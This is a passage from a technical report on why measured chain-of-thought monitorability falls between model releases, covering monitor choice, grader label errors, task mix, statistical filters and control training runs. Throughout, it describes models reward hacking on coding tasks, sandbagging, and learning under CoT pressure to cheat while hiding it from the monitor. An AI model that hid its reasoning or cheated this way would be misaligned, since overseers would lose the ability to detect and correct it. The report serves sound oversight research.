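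One remedy is to have each monitor give a suspicion score from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. The evaluator then sets a threshold at which the monitor flags a fixed share, such as 5 percent, of a separate set of honest transcripts from the old model, and keeps that threshold for the new model. Another remedy is to report the AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a random transcript with the behaviour a higher score than a random one without it. The AUROC needs no threshold, and random guessing gets 0.5.

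The precaution matters for Astra because OpenAI traced most of Astra's deficit among short CoTs in Impossible Coding Tasks to the monitor's threshold. If a swap used only yes-or-no verdicts, researchers could mistake a threshold effect like this for lost information.

### Monitor effort, access and follow-up questions

An evaluator can also make a monitor stronger by letting it reason for longer, as Korbak and colleagues suggested in 2025. OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper on its 2025 evaluation suite, using weak monitors to read the transcripts of stronger models. The score rose when monitors reasoned for longer, and it rose more steeply when they could read the CoT. Running the same monitor at two effort settings is a convenient version of the crossed design because only the effort differs.

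OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions about what they had done and gave the monitor the CoTs they wrote while answering. This improved monitorability too, but it differs from swapping the monitor because the model writes new text. If follow-up questions close the gap in monitorability between the old and new models, the new model can still put the missing evidence into words but left it out the first time. The evaluator can't run this test on stored transcripts and needs both models running, which may be a problem once a developer has retired the old one.

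The text a monitor is allowed to read can matter as much as how strong the monitor is. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied open-weight models that had followed a misleading hint. It found that a monitor that reads only the final answer misses 55.4 percent of the cases in which the CoT acknowledges the hint. In 11.8 percent of all cases where a model followed the hint, neither the CoT nor the answer acknowledged it.

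Access to the CoT does not always help monitors, though. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) found that it helped them detect when a model relied on a hint in grade-school maths, where the CoT and the answer often visibly disagreed. It did not help on commonsense questions, because a model can write a plausible case for almost any answer to them.

What a monitor can see can even change the size of a drop. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared versions of the same models that ran their layers four, six or eight times. For the smaller model, the action-only score on a legal judgment task fell from 93 percent at four loops to 32 percent at eight. On some tasks of this kind, the drop was larger for an action-only monitor than for one that read the CoT. Comparing an old model's CoT-only score with a new model's action-only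 score would therefore mix the effect of changing the monitor's access with the effect of changing the model.

This mistake is easy to make with commercial models because some developers release only a summary of the CoT. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) used a GPT-5 monitor on seven models. The monitor received summaries from three Claude models and the full CoT from the other four. In one test, the user told the model to base a choice on an irrelevant detail and to hide that it had done so. The monitor caught 23 to 38 percent of these cases for the Claude models and 82 to 87 percent for the others. The models themselves may account for some of that difference, but the summaries may also have removed evidence that a stronger monitor could not recover.

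### How far monitors disagree about the same text

The closest published experiment to a full crossed design is by Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. It covers 12 open-weight models and 10,276 cases in which a model changed its answer to match a planted hint. Three classifiers judged whether each CoT acknowledged the hint as a factor in the answer:

- A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", gave an overall rate of 74.4 percent.
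- The same patterns, with a panel of three language models voting on whatever the patterns missed, gave 82.6 percent.
- A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7 percent.

The two classifiers disagreed more about individual models than their averages suggest. The patterns with the panel gave OLMo-3-7B 80.2 percent and the larger OLMo-3.1-32B, from the same family, 71.9 percent. The Sonnet judge gave them 56.9 and 81.0 percent. An evaluator who treated them as an old and a new release would report a drop of 8.3 points with the first classifier and a rise of 24.1 points with the second. The classifiers also ranked the models differently, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two rankings. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the panel and seventh with Sonnet.

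The gap between the panel version and Sonnet was widest for hints that invited sycophancy. The panel version counted 97.3 percent of these CoTs as acknowledging the hint, and Sonnet counted 53.9 percent. Only the panel version marked an acknowledgment in 883 cases, and only Sonnet did in 2. A typical CoT mentioned the professor's suggestion, worked through the chemistry and reported arriving at the same answer. The text patterns counted the mention, while Sonnet classified the reasoning as independent. For hints about the grader, the panel version's rate was 80.6 percent and Sonnet's was 77.7 percent.

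The two classifiers apply different standards for what counts as an acknowledgment, so neither is simply the stronger monitor here. In a crossed design, this would look like a difference in strength. The result also doesn't measure false alarms. The hint had changed the answer in every case, so a classifier that always answered yes would score 100 percent. The classifiers also saw different amounts of text. According to the companion study *Lie to Me* (2026), the Sonnet judge received up to 8,000 characters of each CoT, whereas Young gave the panel 4,000.

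Young recommends using at least two classifiers and reporting the range of their results. For a drop between releases, the range of the drops is more useful than the range of the scores, because two monitors whose scores differ by 10 points on both models can still measure the same drop.

### A baseline without the CoT

A strong monitor may get the right answer without using the CoT. Suppose a new model cheats on nearly every coding task whose tests contradict the instructions, and almost never on other tasks. A monitor that is good at programming can recognise the contradictory tasks and predict cheating from the task alone. In case A above, the strong monitor's score of 0.78 would not be evidence that the new model's CoT is informative.

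To check for this, the evaluator has the same monitor score the same cases without the CoT. Suppose it gets 0.45 for the old model and 0.44 for the new one. The CoT adds 0.35 and 0.34 respectively, which supports the original reading of case A. If it instead gets 0.45 and 0.74, the CoT's contribution falls from 0.35 to 0.04. The new CoT may still contain evidence that the monitor no longer needs, but the high score with the CoT doesn't establish that it does.

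Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, put a mathematical limit on this contribution. Let X be the prompt, Z the CoT and Y the property the monitor is looking for. Their uplift δ is the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the CoT, minus that of an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt. It satisfies

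0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information, or how much the CoT reduces uncertainty about the property for someone who already knows the prompt. If this is 0.02 (in natural-log units), no monitor can gain more than √0.04 = 0.20 in accuracy from the CoT. If it is zero, even a perfect reader gains nothing.

A reference answer can help a monitor a lot. When Yeadon and colleagues gave their monitors the correct answer to each physics question, the average balanced accuracy (the mean of TPR and TNR) rose from 0.637 to 0.796. But a rule that ignored the reasoning and flagged every solution with a wrong final answer scored 0.888. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer but had an error in the reasoning, the monitors did no better with the reference answer than without it.

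Giving the monitors the reference answer also hid differences in their strength. Without it, Qwen3-32B had a balanced accuracy of 0.528 and Claude Fable 5 had 0.844. With it, they caught 96 and 99 percent, respectively, of the solutions with wrong answers. If an evaluator had used these two as the weak and strong monitors and given both the reference answer, the crossed design would have found almost no difference between them on those solutions, regardless of any change in the reasoning.

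### Monitors that read their own family

A monitor may also be better at reading the CoT of models it resembles. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, found evidence that separate RLVR runs develop different language habits even when they start from the same model and use the same data. They suggest that after enough drift, a model might fail to understand another model's CoT even if both trained on the same tasks. This would give Sol an advantage in monitoring its own transcripts and make Astra's drop look larger than it is.

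Leniency would have the opposite effect. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that monitors judge an action more favourably when the context implies that they took it themselves, especially when the action is harmful or the code is wrong. If Sol judged its own misbehaviour leniently, its TPR on Sol's transcripts would be too low, and the drop would look too small. Presenting every transcript as the work of another, unnamed model should reduce this bias, although a monitor might still recognise its own style.

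The size of family effects is unclear. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference among models for their own writing, but cites a study in which judges favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Both results concern preferences between finished texts, and family effects could be quite different when a monitor reads a CoT for signs of misbehaviour.

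Suppose Astra is the second monitor, and the drop is 0.18 with Sol as the monitor but 0.04 with Astra. Astra may be the stronger monitor, or it may just be better at reading its own chains of thought. A third monitor from another developer, about as strong as Astra, would help to tell these explanations apart. If the drop is also about 0.04 with that monitor, strength is the more likely explanation. If it is 0.18, Astra is probably better at reading its own chains of thought.

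With more models and monitors, a regression can estimate the effect of a monitor and model coming from the same family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, included terms for how strict each judge was, how bad each model's responses were and whether the two came from the same family. It found that judges were slightly more lenient toward models from their own family. A simpler precaution is to use monitors unrelated to the models under test, as *Reasoning Jury* (2026) did with its panel of four.

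### When every monitor fails

In case B, the strong monitor's score drops as much as the weak one's. This is evidence that the text contains less information, but doesn't prove it, because the best score any monitor achieves is only a lower bound on what a reader could get out of the text.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which several monitors failed together. A panel of three OpenAI models judged whether another model's analyses of security flaws in code were correct, partly correct or incorrect. The panel saw the code, the CoT, the final answer and a reference answer. It was right on 42 percent of 59 test cases, less than the 53 percent it would have scored by always answering "correct".

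Two human experts given the same material had an agreement of 0.56 with each other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the panel's agreement with either expert was about 0.15. In one case, all three models on the panel, which come from the same company, accepted a claim that a program could write past the end of its memory buffer. The experts rejected the claim because the functions involved all stop reading at the same character, and the panel had the evidence for this too.

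Anwar and colleagues divide such failures into two kinds of error. In an information gap, the monitor cannot infer from the CoT what the model will do. In an elicitation error, the monitor would misjudge the behaviour even with full information about what the model did. The panel's failure looks more like the second kind, since it could see the model's answer. A clearer instruction or more effort might therefore help, though Li and colleagues found that a stricter instruction reversed the errors, so that the panel called almost no analysis correct.

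When the problem is an information gap, the best monitor might be the model itself. In the theory of Anwar and colleagues, a monitor that predicts the outputs with the model's own probabilities has no information gap. They cite an experiment in which a model trained to hide information in its CoT was its own best monitor. An evaluator facing case B should therefore add the new model to the monitors and have human experts read a sample of the CoTs. If either the model or the experts recover the evidence, then the CoT contained it.

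Another check needs no examples of misbehaviour. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) had weaker models continue the unfinished CoTs of stronger ones and measured how often they succeeded. If weak models can continue the old model's reasoning but not the new one's, the new model's reasoning is probably harder for them to follow. This would support case A, although a model can follow reasoning and still miss what is suspicious about it.

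Even a clear result doesn't show which part of training caused the drop. In case B, either a length penalty or direct CoT pressure could have removed the evidence, and the monitors' scores would look the same. Training could also be the cause in case A. Sullivan and Koller proved that, under their assumptions, rewarding only correct answers does not limit how far a CoT can drift from human language. A weak monitor could therefore do worse because ordinary RLVR changed the wording, or because the developer trained the model on terse reasoning. Telling these causes apart requires an experiment that changes the training.

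## Checking the grader and the mix of tasks

Retraining a model is expensive, so an evaluator should first rule out explanations in which the model's reasoning hasn't changed. A different mix of tasks or a change in the grader's errors can lower the monitorability score even when the same monitor reads both models' transcripts. Most of the checks need only stored transcripts and some human time.

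### Two ways to fall from 0.82 to 0.66

Suppose the monitor's TPR is 0.82 for the old model and 0.66 for the new one.

The mix of tasks could explain this. Say the monitor catches 90 percent of the misbehaviour on hard tasks, where both models have to write out a lot of reasoning, and 50 percent on easy tasks, where both write little. Hard tasks account for 80 percent of the old model's misbehaviour but only 40 percent of the new model's, perhaps because the new model can solve many of them honestly. Then

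old model: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

new model: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66.

Wrong labels could produce the same two numbers. Say the monitor catches 90 percent of real misbehaviour and flags 10 percent of innocent transcripts, whichever model wrote them. Of the transcripts that the grader labels as misbehaviour, 10 percent are innocent for the old model and 30 percent for the new one. This could happen if a more capable model finds unusual but honest solutions that the grader's rule counts as cheating. Then

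old model: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

new model: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

A new model that leaves evidence out of its CoT could also score 0.66, so the overall TPR doesn't distinguish the three cases. If only the mix of tasks changed, the TPR on each kind of task stays the same. If the labels got worse, a person reading the transcripts that the monitor seems to have missed will find that many are innocent.

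### Holding the task mix fixed

To remove the effect of the mix, the evaluator computes the TPR for each kind of task and averages the results with the same weights for both models:

TPR* = w₁TPR₁ + w₂TPR₂ + …,

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights for hard and easy tasks, both models in the task-mix example score 0.70 and the drop disappears. If the monitor caught only 70 percent of the new model's misbehaviour on hard tasks, the new model would score 0.60, and a drop of 0.10 would remain.

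The evaluator should choose the weights before looking at the results, because the weights affect the measured size of a real drop. If the TPR falls only on easy tasks, from 0.5 to 0.3, the reweighted drop is 0.04 when easy tasks have a weight of 0.2 and 0.12 when they have a weight of 0.6.

Weighting makes a noticeable difference in published data. In Young's study, the share of CoTs that the Sonnet judge counted as acknowledging the hint ranged from 35.5 to 79.4 percent across the five types of hint. Pooling all the cases gives an overall rate of 69.7 percent, while weighting the five types equally gives 63.3 percent from the same verdicts. The study counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so the mix of hint types depends on which hints each model is susceptible to. Two models could therefore get different pooled rates even if they acknowledged each type of hint at the same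 rate.

Measuring task difficulty in a way that doesn't depend on either model, such as by how long a person needs for the task, avoids two problems. Sorting tasks by CoT length would remove part of the effect under study, because length can be a mediator. Sorting them by each model's success rate would put the same task in different groups for different models.

Comparing matched prompts is a finer version of the same check. The evaluator keeps only the prompts on which both models misbehaved and compares the monitor's TPR on those. This holds every feature of the task fixed, including ones nobody recorded. But it discards a lot of data, and prompts on which both models misbehave may be unusual.

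The TNR needs the same treatment, because honest transcripts also differ in how suspicious they look. In Impossible Coding Tasks, OpenAI found that the monitor's false alarms about Sol came from honest transcripts in which Sol used temporary hacks that it later reverted, tuned on the test set, or used timing tricks. A model that did these things less often would get a higher TNR without being any more open about its cheating.

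### Relabelling by hand

The most direct way to check the grader is to have people label a blind sample. The evaluator draws random transcripts from both models, mixes them, and removes the model's name, the grader's label and the monitor's verdict. Two people label each transcript independently, and a third settles disagreements. The sample doesn't need to be large. With 100 labelled positives from each model and error rates of 10 and 30 percent, the standard error of the difference is about 5.5 percentage points, so the 20-point gap would be easy to detect.

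If e is the share of labelled positives that are innocent and f is the rate at which the monitor flags them, then

measured TPR = (1 − e) × true TPR + e × f.

For the new model in the label-error example, the true TPR is (0.66 − 0.3 × 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.90, the same as for the old model. This calculation assumes that the monitor flags mislabelled transcripts at the same 10 percent rate as ordinary honest work, but transcripts the grader mislabelled probably look more suspicious. If the monitor flags 40 percent of them, the true TPR is about 0.87 for the old model and 0.77 for the new one, so label error explains only part of the drop. It's safer to compute the TPR directly from the relabelled transcripts.

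A common shortcut is to recheck only the cases where the monitor and grader disagree. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) did this for an automated evaluator of jailbreaks, a different task with the same problem. Reviewers relabelled all 84 disagreements without seeing the earlier verdicts. More than a fifth of the evaluator's apparent misses (16 of 74) were label errors because the cases weren't jailbreaks, and 2 of its 10 apparent false alarms were real jailbreaks.

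The shortcut of rechecking only disagreements finds many errors with little work, but it biases the results in the monitor's favour. A recheck can confirm or remove an apparent monitor error, but cases in which the monitor and grader made the same mistake stay in the data. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating on coding tasks, has a similar gap. Its reviewers read every solution that a language model or an automated test had flagged and assumed the rest were honest, so its rate of cheating is a lower bound. In the benchmark, models also sometimes cheated and still failed the visible tests, so a grader that checks only passing solutions will miss some cheating.

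Cheating that the grader misses lowers the measured TNR, because the monitor's correct flags on those transcripts count as false positives. Suppose 5 percent of the transcripts labelled honest contain cheating, and the monitor flags 90 percent of those and clears 90 percent of the truly honest ones. The measured TNR is then 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86, while the true TNR is 0.90.

OpenAI's manual review of Confirmation Consent, which tests whether a model gets the user's approval before certain actions, found errors in both the evaluator and the evaluation's design. Most of the apparent misses were mismatches between the monitor and the grader and showed no sign of hidden reasoning. In some, the user's approval came in a later message that a CoT-only monitor had no access to. In others, the monitor and grader treated different file operations as the one needing approval.

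### Rescoring with a second grader

If hand labeling is too expensive, the evaluator can rescore the same transcripts with a different grader. If the drop disappears, at least one grader is scoring one of the models incorrectly. *Lie to Me* relied on this kind of comparison because, by its account, labeling more than 3,000 cases by hand was prohibitive. But an investigator who only wants to explain a drop between two models could learn a lot from a few hundred hand-labeled cases.

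Two graders can share an error, so agreement between them is limited evidence that their labels are correct. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. Its two graders, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, agreed on whether the model had exploited a shortcut in 93.6 percent of runs. On 25 deliberately difficult cases that were also labeled by a human, each grader matched the human on 19. The graders agreed with each other on 23 of the 25 cases, but matched the human on only 18 of those 23. These figures are too pessimistic for ordinary runs because the cases were chosen to be difficult.

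A grader can also agree with people on most cases and still give the wrong overall rate. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) had several models judge whether the reasoning behind 491 confirmed cases of cheating was deceptive. GPT-5.5 agreed with a human annotator on 87.3 percent of 150 randomly sampled cases, but it labelled 35.4 percent of all 491 cases deceptive, while the human labelled 24.0 percent of the sample deceptive. All the cases came from one checkpoint of a Qwen model, and the judge may make different errors on a model with a different writing style. An audit should therefore include transcripts from both the old and the new model, because an error rate that differs between them distorts the comparison much more than one that is the same for both.

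Labels are less reliable for some questions than for others. For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 agent transcripts, five reviewers audited the full set and changed 5 of the labels that marked a transcript as safe or unsafe, but 165 of the finer labels, which described the source of the risk, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. Intervention evaluations also require judging why a model did something, so their labels are probably noisier than those from a simple check for a forbidden action. Young's classifiers disagreed widely about sycophancy hints, which is consistent with this.

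Differences in label quality can also look like differences in difficulty. *RH-Detect* (2026), which combines several sources of data on detecting cheating, warns that a source with noisier labels may look harder for reasons unrelated to detection. If an evaluator adds a new test with noisy labels to the suite between two releases and scores only the new model on it, the average will probably fall.

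### Labels that nobody can check by hand

Reviewers can't check some labels in an intervention evaluation, because nobody can tell from one transcript whether the hint was decisive. The correction from the opening section divides the monitor's raw TPR by R, the share of hinted answers that the hint must account for.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, proved that this corrected figure is only an upper bound on the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor detects. Take 100 hinted answers, of which the hint caused 75 and the monitor flags 60. At best, all 60 flags fall on the hint-caused answers, which gives 60 / 75 = 0.80. At worst, 25 of the flags fall on answers that the model would have given anyway. That leaves 35 flags for the other 75 answers, or 0.47. In general,

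max(0, (TPR + R − 1) / R) ≤ detection rate ≤ min(1, TPR / R),

where TPR is the raw rate. Collecting more samples measures the two ends more precisely but doesn't bring them together. According to Fu and colleagues, an OpenAI research note of October 20, 2026 derives equivalent bounds.

The range widens as the hint's effect weakens. If a new model resists the hint more, R might fall from 0.75 to 0.50. With a raw TPR of 0.45, the upper bound would then be 0.90 and the lower bound 0. An evaluator who looked only at the upper bound would report an improvement from 0.80 to 0.90, even though the true detection rate might have fallen.

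When Fu and colleagues trained models to be more monitorable, the two bounds moved in opposite directions. For Qwen3.5-4B on one kind of hint, the score that uses the upper bound rose by 12.45 points while the score that uses the lower bound fell by 6.22. We can be certain of a drop in detection from the bounds alone only if the new model's upper bound is below the old model's lower bound, which is a demanding standard. It is better to use hints that point to answers the model never gives without the hint. R is then 1, and both bounds equal the raw TPR.

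### When the new model misbehaves less

A better-aligned model can score lower because it misbehaves less often and in different ways. Suppose the old model cheats in 200 of 1,000 tasks, blatantly in 160 and subtly in 40, and the monitor catches 90 percent of the blatant cases and half of the subtle ones. After new training, the model cheats blatantly in only 8 tasks and subtly in 12, and the monitor catches each kind at the same rate as before. The TPR falls from 0.82 to 0.66, even though the number of undetected cases falls from 36 to about 7.

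The lower TPR in this example is correct, and a developer who relies on the monitor to catch the remaining misbehaviour should know about it. But it isn't evidence that the new model hides more than the old one would have in the same cases, so an evaluator should report each model's rate of misbehaviour along with the monitor's TPR.

The new estimate is also much less certain. The standard error of the TPR is about 0.03 with 200 cases but about 0.11 with 20, so a drop of 0.16 could be chance. For Confirmation Consent at medium effort, most of Astra's advantage with an action-only monitor came from Sol's lower TPR, which was due to just two missed cases.

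Selection of this kind is plausible for Astra. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. (If the system that raised the flags read the CoT, lower monitorability may account for some of this reduction.)

Reweighting by task may not correct for the selection, because the two models can cheat in different ways on the same task. The evaluator could group the cases by what the model did, such as editing the tests or hard-coding an answer, and compare the two models' TPRs within each group. Grouping them by how openly the CoT discusses the cheating would not work, because that is what the comparison is meant to measure.

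Another approach is to instruct both models to misbehave, as ShadeArena does with its forbidden side tasks. This yields many positives of the same kind from both models. But a model following an instruction has no reason to justify the violation, so its reasoning may differ from that of a model that decides to cheat without being told to. A drop that appears both with and without such instructions is more convincing than one that appears in only one of these tests.

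### OpenAI's filters

When Guan and colleagues made most of OpenAI's evaluations public in April 2026, they included rules for leaving out unreliable results. To be kept, an intervention result needs a detectable positive effect in at least 10 percent of its problem instances, where an instance is one problem paired with one intervention. Other results need at least three positives. With three positives the TPR can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so the threshold removes the least reliable results, but those that remain can still be imprecise.

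The evaluator also has to decide which instances show an effect. OpenAI's paper kept every instance whose measured effect was above zero. When there are 30 samples with the intervention and 30 without, almost half of the instances with no true effect will have a measured effect above zero by chance alone. On those instances, the monitor loses points for failing to detect an influence that doesn't exist.

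Requiring a statistically significant effect removes most of these instances, but it creates another problem if the evaluator computes the score from the same samples. An instance with a small true effect passes only when the effect in its samples happens to be larger. Suppose a hint accounts for 20 percent of the hinted answers, but the estimate from the samples that passed the filter is 50 percent. If the monitor flags 15 percent of the hinted answers, its corrected TPR should be 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75, but it comes out as 0.15 / 0.50 = 0.30.

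Cross-fit filtering avoids this by using separate samples for the two purposes:

1. For each instance, randomly split the 30 samples in each condition into 18 for selection and 12 for scoring.
2. In the selection samples, subtract the rate of the target behaviour without the intervention from the rate with it.
3. Keep the instance if this effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error.
4. Compute g-mean² from the scoring samples alone, provided they also show a positive effect.
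5. Average over the instances that remain.

For example, if a model gives the hinted answer 3 times out of 18 without the hint, the instance passes only if the model gives that answer at least 9 times out of 18 with the hint. Of 1,000 instances with no true effect, roughly 25 pass the selection step by chance, and about half of those drop out because the scoring samples show no positive effect.

This method showed that the sandbagging alarm described in the opening section was false. The average effect size had fallen towards zero along with the score, which was an earlier warning sign. Other developers have begun to use the method too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used it to compare Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size.

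### How filtering can bias a comparison

Cross-fitting makes each model's score more reliable, but the filter runs separately for each model. It may keep different instances for the old and new models, which would bring back the task-mix problem. For example, if the new model has learned to ignore obvious hints, the filter will keep mostly instances with subtle hints, because only those still affect the model.

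Reporting thresholds can also change a model's average by removing whole evaluations from it. Suppose both models score 0.9 on one evaluation and 0.5 on another. If the new model responds to the intervention in the first evaluation too rarely to meet the 10 percent threshold, that result is left out. The new model's average is then 0.5, compared with 0.7 for the old model, although no score changed. OpenAI partly guarded against this in its charts of individual environments for Astra and Sol by including only environments where both models had reportable results at a majority of effort settings. However, those settings may differ between the two models.

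Strong effects are also more likely to pass the filter. With 18 samples per condition, an intervention that raises the rate of the target behaviour from 20 to 70 percent passes about 94 percent of the time, while one that raises it only to 40 percent passes about 27 percent. If models are less likely to mention a hint that only slightly influenced them, the filter removes many of the cases that the monitor would have missed, and a model with many weak effects looks more monitorable than it is.

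Studies also differ in how large an effect an intervention must have for a case to be included. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* excludes cases where the intervention meaningfully changed behaviour in less than 5 percent of instances, which is half of OpenAI's threshold. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* averages over questions with any positive measured effect, so the averages for the four-loop and eight-loop versions of a model may cover different questions.

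The evaluator can fix this by scoring both models on the same instances. They run the selection step for each model, keep the instances that pass for both, and compute the scores from the held-out samples. If the drop remains, differences in what passed the filter can't explain it. If the drop disappears, the evaluator should check how many instances are left before concluding that the filter was responsible. Publishing the share of instances that passed for each model also helps, because a large change in that share is a reason to distrust the comparison.

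### Problems the model has seen before

When the tasks stay the same, a newer model's training data may still include the problems or their solutions, which is known as contamination. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, so its CoT can be short or empty on those problems even if it would reason at length on new ones. The measured drop is real for that test but won't carry over to other tasks.

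Contamination is a particular concern when the proposed explanation is greater no-CoT capability. UK AISI estimated how long a person needs for the mathematics competition problems that a model solves half the time without writing any reasoning. The results, which OpenAI published in Astra's system card, were 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. UK AISI cautioned that contamination may have inflated the estimate and that it had limited time for testing. If Astra remembered some of the solutions, the gain in silent reasoning from Sol to Astra is smaller than the almost ninefold difference between these figures, and it would explain less of the drop in monitorability.

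A second estimate makes it less likely that contamination accounts for the whole increase. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 benchmarks that cover much more than mathematics and put Astra's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. Without a CoT, Astra matched or exceeded GPT-5.5's accuracy on 33 of the benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, Astra scored 55 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 1 percent.

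The number of minutes is much less certain than the increase. Astra got at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few difficult tasks to locate its limit. A direct fit to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gave 2.5 hours. Adding ten hypothetical benchmarks of very long tasks, and assuming Astra scored zero on them, reduced this to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks it had saturated gave 9 minutes. GPT-5.5's 95 percent interval runs from under a minute to 62 minutes. The data support a large rise in no-CoT capability, but not a precise ratio that an investigator could use to calculate how much monitorability should have fallen as a result.

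To test for contamination, an evaluator can write new problems of the same kind and difficulty after the new model's training cutoff, then run both models on the old and new problems. If monitorability falls by 0.15 on the old problems and by 0.05 on the new ones, contamination may account for about 0.10 of the drop. OpenAI's suite allows another comparison, because its public release includes problems from the AIME, a well-known school maths competition, but leaves out evaluations that use private or restricted data. If models trained after April 2026 lose more monitorability on the public part than on the private part, exposure to the test is a likely reason, although the two parts also contain different kinds of task.

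A model may also recognise that it is in a test without having seen the problem. It might then behave better than usual, which leaves fewer positives, or write a more guarded CoT. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being evaluated limits what its alignment results show. OpenAI also measures how often Astra reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, but only when this appears in the CoT. If Astra now writes down less of its reasoning in general, this measure could fall even if Astra recognises tests as often as before.

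Dividing transcripts by whether the CoT mentions a test is therefore a weak check. A better one is to make the tasks more realistic, for example by replacing artificial file names and implausible instructions with material from real projects, and to run both models on both versions. If the drop is much smaller on the realistic version, it probably comes from how the new model responds to tests. If the drop is just as large, and remains after the evaluator has matched the tasks and corrected the labels, the model's training is more likely to be the cause.

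## Control training runs without pressure on the chain of thought

If checks on the monitor, the labels and the tasks don't explain a drop in monitorability, the developer has to look for the cause by training models. A control run tests one suspected cause by leaving it out of training. Direct CoT pressure suits this test well because it is a specific term in the reward, so the developer can remove it and keep the rest of the training the same.

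### The design

The comparison needs two versions of the same training:

1. Start every run from the same checkpoint, saved just before the pressure began.
2. Give every run the same tasks, number of steps, task reward and limit on response length. Half of the runs also get the reward or penalty on the CoT. The other half are the controls.
3. Repeat both versions with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made during training.
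4. Score every run with the same monitor and the same labels before training, at several points during it and at the end.

Suppose both versions start with a g-mean² of 0.80. The pressured run ends at 0.50 and the control at 0.65. Then

effect of the pressure = (0.50 − 0.80) − (0.65 − 0.80) = −0.15.

The pressure accounts for half of the 0.30 fall, and the other half would have happened without it. A developer who had only the pressured run would attribute the whole fall to the pressure, overestimating its effect by a factor of two. Because both versions start from the same checkpoint, the effect is the gap between their final scores. The developer needs the starting score only to work out what share of the fall that gap represents.

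Whether a gap of 0.15 is more than chance depends on the number of seeds and on how much final scores vary between otherwise identical runs. If those scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, three runs of each version give the gap a standard error of about 0.04, and 0.15 is clearly more than chance. If the standard deviation is 0.15, the standard error is about 0.12 and the result is inconclusive.

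In Yan and Hewitt's coding task, one model's score averaged 0.27 across training runs, with a standard deviation just as large. Some runs on this task produced long CoTs containing a draft of the program, which the monitor could check. In others, the CoT shrank to short phrases such as "Output code", so the average describes neither kind of run. With that much variation, an experimenter would need almost 60 runs of each version to bring the standard error of the difference between them down to 0.05.

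The two versions may also learn at different speeds. Comparing them after the same number of steps measures the CoT term's effect on this training run. Comparing them at the same task performance comes closer to measuring how much monitorability the developer gave up for a given level of capability. The results can differ, so the experimenter should choose which comparison to use in advance.

Deleting the CoT term also changes the size and noisiness of the reward, which can itself affect learning. A more careful control keeps a term of the same size but takes its value from the CoT of an unrelated attempt. The reward is then about as noisy as before, but the model can't raise the term by changing what it writes.

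### The first comparison

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, March 2025) describes the first experiment of this kind. The researchers trained a reasoning model, less advanced than OpenAI's best at the time, to repair small codebases. Each codebase came with unit tests, short programs that check whether the code works, and the model earned a reward when all of them passed. The researchers deliberately left a simple way to cheat, told the model not to use it, and wrote a program that could detect when it did.

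The baseline model was rewarded only for passing the tests. The pressured model also had to avoid triggering a monitor, GPT-4o, which read its CoT but not its actions. The baseline model cheated more as training went on, and did so openly in its CoT. By about halfway through, the monitor caught nearly all of its cheating. The pressured model produced more genuine solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at what the paper calls a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. Since g-mean² cannot exceed the TPR, a score computed from the pressured model's results would be close to zero however few false alarms the monitor raised.

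The baseline run makes the attribution convincing because it shows that RL on these tasks did not by itself make the CoT less informative. The monitor's TPR rose in the baseline run, so comparing the pressured model with its own starting point would have understated the damage. For example, if the TPR had started at 0.60, that comparison would show a loss of at most 0.60, while the gap to the baseline was almost 1.

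The timing of the measurements also mattered. Early in training, the pressured model solved more tasks honestly and cheated no more than the baseline, so the pressure looked like a pure improvement. Baker and colleagues also tested both models with a filter that discarded flagged solutions and let the model try again, up to 32 times. About a quarter of the way through training, the share of accepted solutions that involved cheating began to rise quickly for the pressured model but stayed low for the baseline. A control run that stopped before this point would have made the pressure look harmless.

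The two models also cheated at different rates, so it helps to count undetected cases as well. The paper plots the cheating rates without stating them. If, for example, the baseline cheated in 80 of 100 attempts and the monitor caught 76, while the pressured model cheated in 40 and the monitor caught 1, undetected cheating would rise from 4 cases to 39 even though total cheating halved. A developer who had only the monitor's reports would see a fall from 76 cases to 1 and might think the problem had gone away.

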